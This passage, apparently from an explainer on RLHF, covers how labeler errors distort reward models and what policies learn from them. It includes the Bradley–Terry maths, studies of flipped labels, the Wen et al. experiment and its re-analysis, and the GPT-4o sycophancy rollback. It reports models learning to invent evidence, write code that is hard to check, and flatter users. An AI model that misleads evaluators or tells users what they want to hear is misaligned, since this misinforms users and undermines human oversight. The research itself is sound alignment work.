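Pay can also influence which problems people report. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), some annotators wrote feedback on answers, while others edited the answers to address it. When the two groups disagreed, the researchers found that the feedback writers were right much more often. The researchers suspected that editors had a reason to overlook serious problems, because fixing them would take more work.

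*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that encourages workers to skip questions they are unsure about. The employer knows the answers to a few "gold" questions in each batch, but workers can't tell which ones they are. In an example with three gold questions, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles for each one the worker gets right. Skipping a gold question leaves the bonus unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering a gold question with probability *p* of being right multiplies the expected bonus by 2*p*, so it pays to answer only if *p* is above 50%.

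That threshold is too low for preference comparisons, because a coin toss is right half the time. Developers could discourage guessing by setting the threshold at 75% confidence, so that each correct answer would multiply the bonus by 4/3 instead of 2. With three gold questions and the same 80-cent maximum, the bonus would start at about 34 cents, which a worker could keep by skipping everything. With ten gold questions, that worker would get only 4.5 cents.

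Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only kind of rule that makes honest skipping the best strategy while paying the minimum to anyone whose answers to gold questions are all wrong. They tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, in nine experiments on images, text and speech. Workers paid under the rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who couldn't skip and earned a fixed amount per correct answer, and total pay was similar or lower. Majority votes also had fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or less.

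The experiment introduced the skip option and the new payment rule together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. The researchers considered the results preliminary because workers had little time to get used to the rule. The questions also had short, definite answers. Using the rule for long answers would require reliable gold labels, which are expensive to produce, and a labeler who correctly disagreed with a wrong gold label would lose the whole bonus.

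A bonus for accuracy can't give labelers knowledge they lack. Jain and colleagues offered labelers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least 80% of sentences correctly. On sentences that an AI fact-checker had found difficult, labelers offered the bonus were 68.9% accurate, compared with 67.3% for those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

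## How labeling errors enter the reward model

The reward model can tolerate random errors in a fairly large share of the labels, but systematic errors can train it to score wrong answers above correct ones, however many labels the developers collect.

### From choices to scores

In most reward models, the formula that turns score gaps into odds is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a labeler prefers A is:

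*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. A choice rate of *p* corresponds to a score gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the model a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple training rule.

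That rule assigns a penalty, or loss, to each comparison:

loss = −ln *P*(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the reward model gives the labeler's choice a 90% probability, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. If labelers choose A over B in 74% of comparisons of a certain kind, the average loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 74% probability, which means scoring A 1.05 points above B. The calculation is the same whether or not A is correct.

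Developers rarely collect many labels for the same pair of answers, so the reward model has to learn from groups of similar pairs, such as those with one confident answer and one hedged answer. The rates in the following examples apply to such groups.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose labelers choose the correct answer with probability *p*, but a share *e* of the recorded labels flips at random, perhaps because people click the wrong button. The correct answer is then recorded as the winner if the labeler chose it and the label didn't flip, which has probability (1 − *e*)*p*, or if the labeler chose the other answer and the label flipped, which has probability *e*(1 − *p*). The total probability is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

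Suppose the correct answer would win 90% of comparisons without labeling errors (*p* = 0.9), but 20% of labels are flipped at random (*e* = 0.2). It then wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons. Its score lead over the incorrect answer shrinks from 2.20 points to 1.05, but it still scores higher. Given enough labels, the order survives any random error rate below 50%.

Large gaps shrink the most. If *p* is 0.99, the same errors reduce the gap from 4.60 points to 1.35. The 99% preference was twice as strong as the 90% one before the errors and is only about 30% stronger afterwards, so random errors bring the penalty for a glaring mistake closer to the penalty for a moderate one.

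Random errors make labels less informative. When labelers are almost evenly split between two responses, ranking them correctly with the same certainty takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)<sup>2</sup> times as many comparisons, where *e* is the error rate. This means 2.8 times as many with 20% random errors and 25 times as many with 40%. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions. The results still followed the same scaling trend, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that more samples are needed to average out the noise.

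### What happens when researchers flip labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a reward model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The predicted probabilities also moved toward 50%, as the formula implies.

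The effect of "50% noise" on a reward model depends on how the noise is defined. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance when half its labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which used graded ratings, replaced half the labels with arbitrary ones. Some of these would have matched the originals by luck, and the score on a standard benchmark fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

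Labeling errors can damage a reward model much more than its accuracy suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But flipping about 16% halved the smaller model's average score gap, and flipping about 33% halved the larger model's. For true preference rates of up to 90%, the formula predicts that the gap halves when between 19% and 25% of labels are flipped. This is roughly the right range, but the formula doesn't explain the difference between the models.

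Random flips also strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its score, which the formula doesn't predict. It rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Flipping labels at random can't create a preference for length, but it may obscure subtle signals before crude ones. If so, random errors could hurt factual accuracy more than the formula predicts, because correctness is usually harder to detect than length.

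Wu also flipped the labels on selected pairs. Flipping the 30% with the clearest winners changed the smaller model's ranking on 23% of test pairs, while flipping the closest 30% changed it on 40%. Flipping half of all labels at random changed it on 44%. Every pair in the closest 30% got the opposite label, so the errors within that group weren't random. Real errors are also uneven. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

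### Systematic errors can reverse the order

Suppose answer A sounds confident but contains a mistake, while answer B is correct but hedged. The labeler notices the mistake with probability *d* and then chooses B. If they miss it, they choose A with probability *c* because it sounds more certain. The labeler therefore chooses B with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*).

Labelers might compare answer A, which contains a factual mistake, with answer B, which is correct. If they notice the mistake 30% of the time and choose B when they do, but otherwise choose A 80% of the time, B wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of comparisons. A reward model that matches this rate scores the wrong answer about 0.24 points higher than the correct one.

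Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the wrong order more certain. B has about a one-in-ten chance of winning a majority of 100 such comparisons by luck, and practically no chance of winning a majority of 10,000.

If labelers always choose the correct answer, B, when they notice the mistake in the wrong answer, A, and choose A with probability *c* when they miss it, the two answers win equally often when labelers notice the mistake with probability *d* = (*c* − 0.5)/*c*. When labelers who miss the mistake choose A 80% of the time, B scores higher only if labelers notice the mistake more than 37.5% of the time. That threshold falls to about 17% if they choose A 60% of the time, and rises to 50% if they always choose A. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of faulty answers written in an assertive style. At that rate, A scores higher if labelers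 who miss the mistake choose it more than 55% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a related result about answers that agree with a user's false belief. They assumed unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections exactly when the average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is positive, where *p* is the probability that a labeler prefers an agreeing answer to a correction.

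This average can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose labelers favor the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average is slightly negative, so corrections score higher. A few mistakes that nearly everyone notices can therefore outweigh many that most labelers miss.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the belief. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

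A reward model's scores can also differ from the human judgements they are supposed to predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as length and found that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of tests. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for hedged statements. People in the underlying datasets also disfavored hedges, and they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. In the example, B may therefore lose mainly because it hedges, rather than because A sounds especially sure.

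### A ranking doesn't show how bad an error is

According to The Decoder, Schulman also said in his 2023 talk that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but gives no effective signal of how much better or more correct it is. He considered this an obstacle to teaching a model when to express uncertainty, because that requires weighing how bad a wrong answer is against how bad a cautious one is.

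The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the score gap between two answers from how consistently people choose one over the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an obvious spelling error with dangerously wrong medical advice. If nearly everyone rejects both, the two errors produce the same score gap, even though the medical error is far more serious.

Missed errors can lead a reward model to penalize a serious error less than a trivial one. Suppose labelers notice a spelling error 95% of the time and a wrong drug dose 30% of the time, and choose at random when they notice nothing. The answer without the error then wins 97.5% of comparisons when the error is a misspelling and 65% when it is a wrong dose. The reward model learns a penalty of about 3.7 points for the misspelling and 0.6 for the wrong dose.

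Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only rankings can always select the best model. For example, one model might be better at medical questions and another at writing emails. Two developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about emails. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. A developer could add weights for different subjects, but the comparisons can't supply those weights.

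### Ratings, margins and claim-level labels

Other kinds of label carry more information. In the canal task, a labeler who doesn't notice the mistake about pumps might record the following:

| Type of label | What the labeler records | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | A beats B | How much better A is, and why |
| Rating | A gets 6 out of 7, B gets 5 | Whether a point means the same to every labeler |
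| Margin | A is worth $2 more than B | Why A is worth more |
| Claim-level labels | All 40 claims in A are true | How much each claim matters |

An answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't necessarily one-fifth as good as an answer rated 5. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these amounts. The labelers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making an ordinary comparison.

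The researchers used the margins in a new version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The new version trains the model to match the size of each margin. On held-out pairs, the resulting model favored the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO. When the researchers weighted pairs by how much labelers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The new version did worse than ordinary DPO on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. This trade is reasonable if the margins reflect what matters, but the payments were hypothetical, and labelers wouldn't offer anything to fix an error they hadn't noticed.

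Claim-level labels keep correctness separate from style. If a labeler marks a claim as true, another person can check that verdict without guessing what influenced the labeler's overall choice. Developers can also give a dangerous claim more weight than a trivial one. However, labelers have to check every claim, and the labels don't show what a response left out.

Written explanations are cheaper but may be unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose between answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When the page showed them the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate". Explanations like those Mercor collects may therefore not show why a labeler chose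 an answer.

### Correcting for noisy labels

If developers know the random error rate, they can adjust the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called robust DPO, which uses this formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × loss with the recorded label − *e* × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2*e*)

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. At *e* = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. According to the guide, most real annotation noise falls within error rates of 5–20%.

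The same correction can make systematic errors worse. In the earlier example, the correct answer won 44% of comparisons. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are wrong at random would estimate its true win rate as (0.44 − 0.2)/0.6 = 40%. The wrong answer's lead would then grow from 0.24 points to 0.41.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate error rate for each comparison, based on the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's own scores. If the estimated error rate is above 50%, their method can train the model toward the opposite label. This could in principle correct a wrong label, but none of those features directly shows whether a claim is true. Xu and colleagues also assume that errors usually come from outside causes, such as distraction. But a labeler who is paying full attention can still choose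 the wrong answer because of a false belief, such as that pumps fill canal locks.

Another approach is to find suspicious labels and reverse them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a model disagreed with, which made up 25% of one dataset and 20% of another, and models trained on the corrected data performed better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also found that reversing labels it identified as incorrect improved a reward model. This can work when most labels for similar pairs are right. If most labelers prefer a confident mistake, a model trained on their choices will tend to disagree with the minority who noticed the mistake, and the method could reverse the correct labels.

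Disagreement between reward models may also fail to reveal labeling errors. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models independently on the same data and found that they often gave the same answer different scores. He proposes limiting how far the policy moves toward answers whose scores are uncertain. Some of this variation may be harmless, because only the differences between a model's scores for different answers matter. If all ten models learned from labelers with the same bias, they may agree on the wrong answer.

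A set of correct labels would help developers choose among these methods. In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), 20% of comparisons had correct labels and served as a validation set. For long factual answers, correct labels require slow, expensive checking by experts.

### How well reward models recognize facts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 475 factual prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors.

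| Model | Correct choices on factual prompts |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72-billion-parameter version | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8-billion-parameter Llama version | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |

The Skywork model is the only conventional reward model in this table that outputs a score; the others are language models acting as judges. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. The gold labels came from two language models that had to agree on whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers did spot checks. An answer could still be labeled accurate if both models missed an error in it. *RM-Bench* (2024) used human checks instead. Its test of factual errors started with 519 prompts, but only 183 remained after people verified both the correct answers and the errors inserted into them.

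Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of preference data and found that one was better for factuality while the other was better for safety and staying on topic. Combining them gave the best average results.

A reward model can score well on factual prompts and still may not favor a correct answer when it is hedged. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model in the table, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

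Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding and subtracting a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Such corrections can go too far. Some newer reward models designed not to favor long answers had begun to penalize them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

On questions the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Using the same technique to subtract the pattern for agreement with users couldn't reduce this without drawbacks, such as making the models less likely to favor a user's correct suggestion.

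## What a model learns from a flawed reward

In the earlier example of a confident mistake against a hedged but correct answer, labelers chose the mistake in 56% of comparisons, which gave it a score 0.24 points higher. Training the policy on such scores can turn that small difference into a strong tendency to give confident wrong answers. Training also makes correct answers more common where they score higher, so it can leave a model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

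### How training enlarges a small gap

In its usual form, the last step of RLHF tries to maximize:

average score − β × drift

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the policy now gives.

Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer, A, and the correct answer, B, equally often. Let *q* be the probability of A after training. As *q* rises, the average score increases at a rate of 0.24 and the penalty increases at a rate of β ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The score minus the penalty is highest when these rates are equal. At that point the odds of A are exp(0.24/β), or about 11 to 1 for β = 0.1.

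The general rule for any two answers is:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β)

| Penalty strength, β | Odds of the wrong answer | How often the policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 120 to 1 | 99% |

With β = 1, the policy gives the wrong answer exactly as often as labelers chose it. With a smaller β, and so a weaker penalty, the model can almost always give an answer that only a slim majority of labelers chose. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving β.

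The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the wrong answer. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same gap with β = 0.1 raises that to 10%, rather than 92%. A model that almost never makes a particular mistake is therefore fairly safe from a small bias toward that mistake.

The formula also shows why random labeling errors do little damage at this stage. In the earlier example, random errors shrank the correct answer's lead from 2.20 points to 1.05. With β = 0.1, a lead of 1.05 still favors the correct answer by about 36,000 to 1. The lead can therefore shrink by half with little effect on the policy, as long as it still favors the correct answer.

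Real training only approximates this result, because it may stop early and because what a network learns from one question also affects its answers to others.

### An experiment on people's ability to spot errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training a model on a flawed reward makes its mistakes harder for people to notice.

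In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit determined the correct answer. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

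The researchers first trained small models to imitate good answers, using Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They then continued with reinforcement learning against one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for reading:** a reward model that had learned to predict people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- **General reward for reading:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
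- **Reward for programming:** a point for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so this was meant to imitate them.

The programming reward approximated evaluators' verdicts reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests.

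For the main measurements, real people judged answers to 250 questions per task. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody saw the same question twice.

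| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Missed errors, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the general reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, roughly chance with two options. People approved more answers because they accepted more wrong ones. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, people misjudged more than half of the answers.

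The missed-error rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result isn't due to a few easily misled evaluators.

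The evaluators' comments suggest that the model for reading questions invented evidence both before and after training, but before training some of it was nonsense or supported the other option. After training, it invented relevant-looking statistics and argued for only one side. Programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the full tests, but its clear layout let an evaluator see that it had left out a condition. The one written after training passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it and wrote three tests instead, all of which it passed.

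Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and missed errors increased much less. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result, though this check used only 160 of the questions.

### What the re-analysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy in the reading experiment received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o classified this as too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story.

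In most cases, then, the policy could not work out the answer, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The main way to raise the score was to argue more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code with the general reward, the score rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original. But the trained model also picked the same letter in about 98% of cases, so it was no longer meaningfully choosing between the options.

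They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to distinguish quotations that matched the story from ones that didn't. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Because the re-analysis changed several things at once, it included another version with the new model and prompts but with the same text missing as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. However, even in this version, the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or the older prompts as well as on the missing text, and the re-analysis did not separate the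 effects of the model and the prompts.

The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. About 30% to 35% of problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input and were cut off at the end. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of its effect. They also did not re-run the experiment with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, or repeat any of the human evaluations.

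### The reply, and what survives

In a reply published with one version of the re-analysis, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They still considered the effect on people unintended, because they had not instructed the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories can.

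The first argument is partly right, because labelers do judge answers without the material they need, as with the shop's private code. But a hurried person with the story on screen can still look up a quotation, as the experiment's evaluators could, while a reward model without the story can't. The argument also doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story. A labeler's lack of time makes the feedback worse, but it doesn't stop the policy from reading the text it has to answer questions about.

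Nothing in the re-analysis casts doubt on the human measurements, which showed that people missed many more errors in the trained models' answers. The experiment therefore shows that training against a weak check can make errors harder for people to find, even when those people don't take part in the training. The programming result is the stronger evidence for this, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and two easy tests are a realistic weak check.

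The claim that a standard RLHF pipeline produces this effect does not hold for the reading task, at least with the general reward. The size of the increase in missed errors is also a poor estimate of the effect of commercial training. The programming reward came from a program, not a model trained on people's judgements. The study therefore has no setting in which a reward model learned from people, had the information needed to judge correctness, and still taught the policy to mislead evaluators. Such an effect is possible, and the odds formula gives a reason to expect it wherever labelers favor convincing mistakes, but these experiments don't establish how common it is.

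### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues used the odds formula to work out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. They calculated exp(*r*/β) for each answer the starting model might give, where *r* is the answer's score, and averaged it separately over the agreeing answers and the corrections. Training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average.

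When the penalty is strong, this is nearly the same as comparing average scores. When it is weak, a few answers with very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose a starting model agrees and corrects equally often. All its corrections score 0.5. Of its agreeing answers, 99% score 0, and the most charming 1% score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.03, so developers who compared only average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. With β = 1 it does, from 50% to 42%. But with β = 0.5 agreement rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 the policy almost always agrees.

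The researchers tested their prediction with best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model drafts *N* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Like training on the reward, this favors high-scoring answers, but it doesn't change the model. They sorted factual questions by whether answers that agreed with the user or answers that corrected the user had the higher average score. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often where correction did. They also found that a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than its supervised version did.

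Best-of-*N* uses only the order of the scores, which gives it a weakness that the odds formula doesn't have. If every wrong answer scored even slightly above every right one, a single wrong draft would be enough to make the final answer wrong. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would then return a wrong answer 47% of the time when *N* is 64.

The same mathematics suggests subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief. If every agreeing answer leads by 0.24 points, subtracting 0.24 keeps agreement at its starting level. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement also changes the rest of the policy's behavior as little as possible, but they did not train a model this way. The method would require a reliable way to detect agreement, whether explicit or implied. It would also require knowing which beliefs are false, because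 the penalty applies only when the user is wrong. Judgements from labelers who shared the user's misconception can't supply that information.

### Users' thumbs and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

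ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see if the sycophancy went away. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy.

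A small change in how developers weigh two signals can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, while the users' signal scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. With β = 0.1, a policy that started at even odds would correct the user about seven times for every time it agreed. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher, and the policy would agree nearly three times for every correction. Each signal may look useful when tested alone, as OpenAI's individual changes did.

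This episode is evidence about users rather than paid labelers. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own question, often to their own opinion, while a paid labeler usually judges a reply to a stranger. Users also have no second answer to compare it with and no instructions to put truth first, and they can ignore the buttons unless they feel strongly. OpenAI did not specify how much of its main signal came from paid labelers, so we can't conclude from the episode that they would have prevented the problem. The study of Anthropic's data found that labelers have also favored answers that match a user's beliefs.

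Shapira and colleagues predict that models will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also judge the answers than if separate labelers judge them. They reason that people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that confirm it, and when the user is also the labeler, the labeler shares every false belief the user has. The prediction is untested, but it would apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, votes on public comparison sites, and paid projects in which labelers write their own prompts.

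Like the training, OpenAI's checks before the release did not properly account for sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them measured it. In a trial, a small group of users liked the new model, as one would expect if the training had taught it to win users' approval. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

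### Evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful

InstructGPT provides some of the best-known evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares it with GPT-3 and with the supervised version, which was trained only to imitate example answers.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised version | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up details, on tasks with a supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
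| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT made up fewer details than GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text, and it scored higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. But it was trained first to imitate human-written answers and then with reinforcement learning, so only a comparison with the version trained by imitation alone isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Imitation cut the rate of made-up details by about four-fifths, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled that lower rate. On TruthfulQA, imitation didn't help, and reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score.

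Both gains are somewhat uncertain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives InstructGPT's rate of made-up details as 21%, not 17.2%, though either figure is far below GPT-3's. For TruthfulQA, it relies on human evaluations and describes the improvement as small but significant. Two of TruthfulQA's creators, thanked in the acknowledgements, pointed out that automatic scoring had overstated the gains, so the near-doubling in the table may be too high. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

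Nobody has shown why the two measures moved in different directions. One possibility is that labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, and a summary with an extra detail can seem more helpful than one without it. Instructions to reward humility may have reduced false answers on TruthfulQA. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood.

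The corrected reading experiment is a second piece of evidence. Chandna and colleagues used a reward model trained on general human preferences, not on correct answers to reading questions, and accuracy still rose by 23 percentage points. With the story available, a reward model based on people's imperfect judgements evidently favored correct answers often enough to teach the policy to find them. The experiment covered only one task with a small model, and the answers were in the text.

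### What decides the direction

A model can become more truthful on average while getting worse on the questions where labelers are most easily fooled. Suppose a starting model gives the right and wrong answers equally often. The reward scores the right answer 0.24 points higher on 65% of questions and the wrong answer 0.24 points higher on the other 35%. With β = 0.1, training lowers the overall error rate from 50% to about 37%, but raises it to 92% on the questions where the reward favors the wrong answer. A benchmark made up mostly of questions that people can judge would show only the improvement.

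What a model learns to do on a given kind of question depends first on whether the reward model scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones. For that to happen, enough labelers must notice the errors, and the reward model must have the information needed to detect them.

The policy also has to be able to produce the right answer. Multiplying the odds of an answer has little effect if the starting model almost never gives it. In the original reading experiment, the policy could rarely work out the answer from 482 tokens of the story, so even a perfect reward model could have taught it little about answering correctly. It could still learn to argue persuasively, since that doesn't require the rest of the story.

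A model may only appear more truthful after training if the people who measure its errors have the same weaknesses as those who supplied the training data. Suppose a model makes an error in 30% of its answers both before and after training, but the share of errors that evaluators miss rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, as it did in the reading experiment. The evaluators would report errors in about 18% of answers before training and 10% afterwards. Labelers also measured how often InstructGPT made up details, although they could check its answers against a supplied text. For answers from memory, a falling error rate is convincing only if it is measured in a way that training hasn't taught the model to satisfy, such as with tests it never trained on or by experts with enough time to check.

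## Helping labelers check facts with sources, AI assistants and experts

The labeler in the canal task would have had an easier job if the answers had been required to quote their sources. Answer B could have included a passage about water flowing down from Gatun Lake, but a passage supporting answer A's claim about pumps would have been hard to find. Developers have tried helping labelers with quotations, AI fact-checkers and debates between two AIs, and have also tried using labelers who know more.

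### Answers that quote their sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, copy out passages and write answers that cite them. Labelers compared pairs of these answers and judged whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not have to research the facts themselves. Schulman, who worked on the project, said on the podcast Talk RL that the labelers didn't necessarily know anything about the topics, and that judging the answers without citations would have been really hard.

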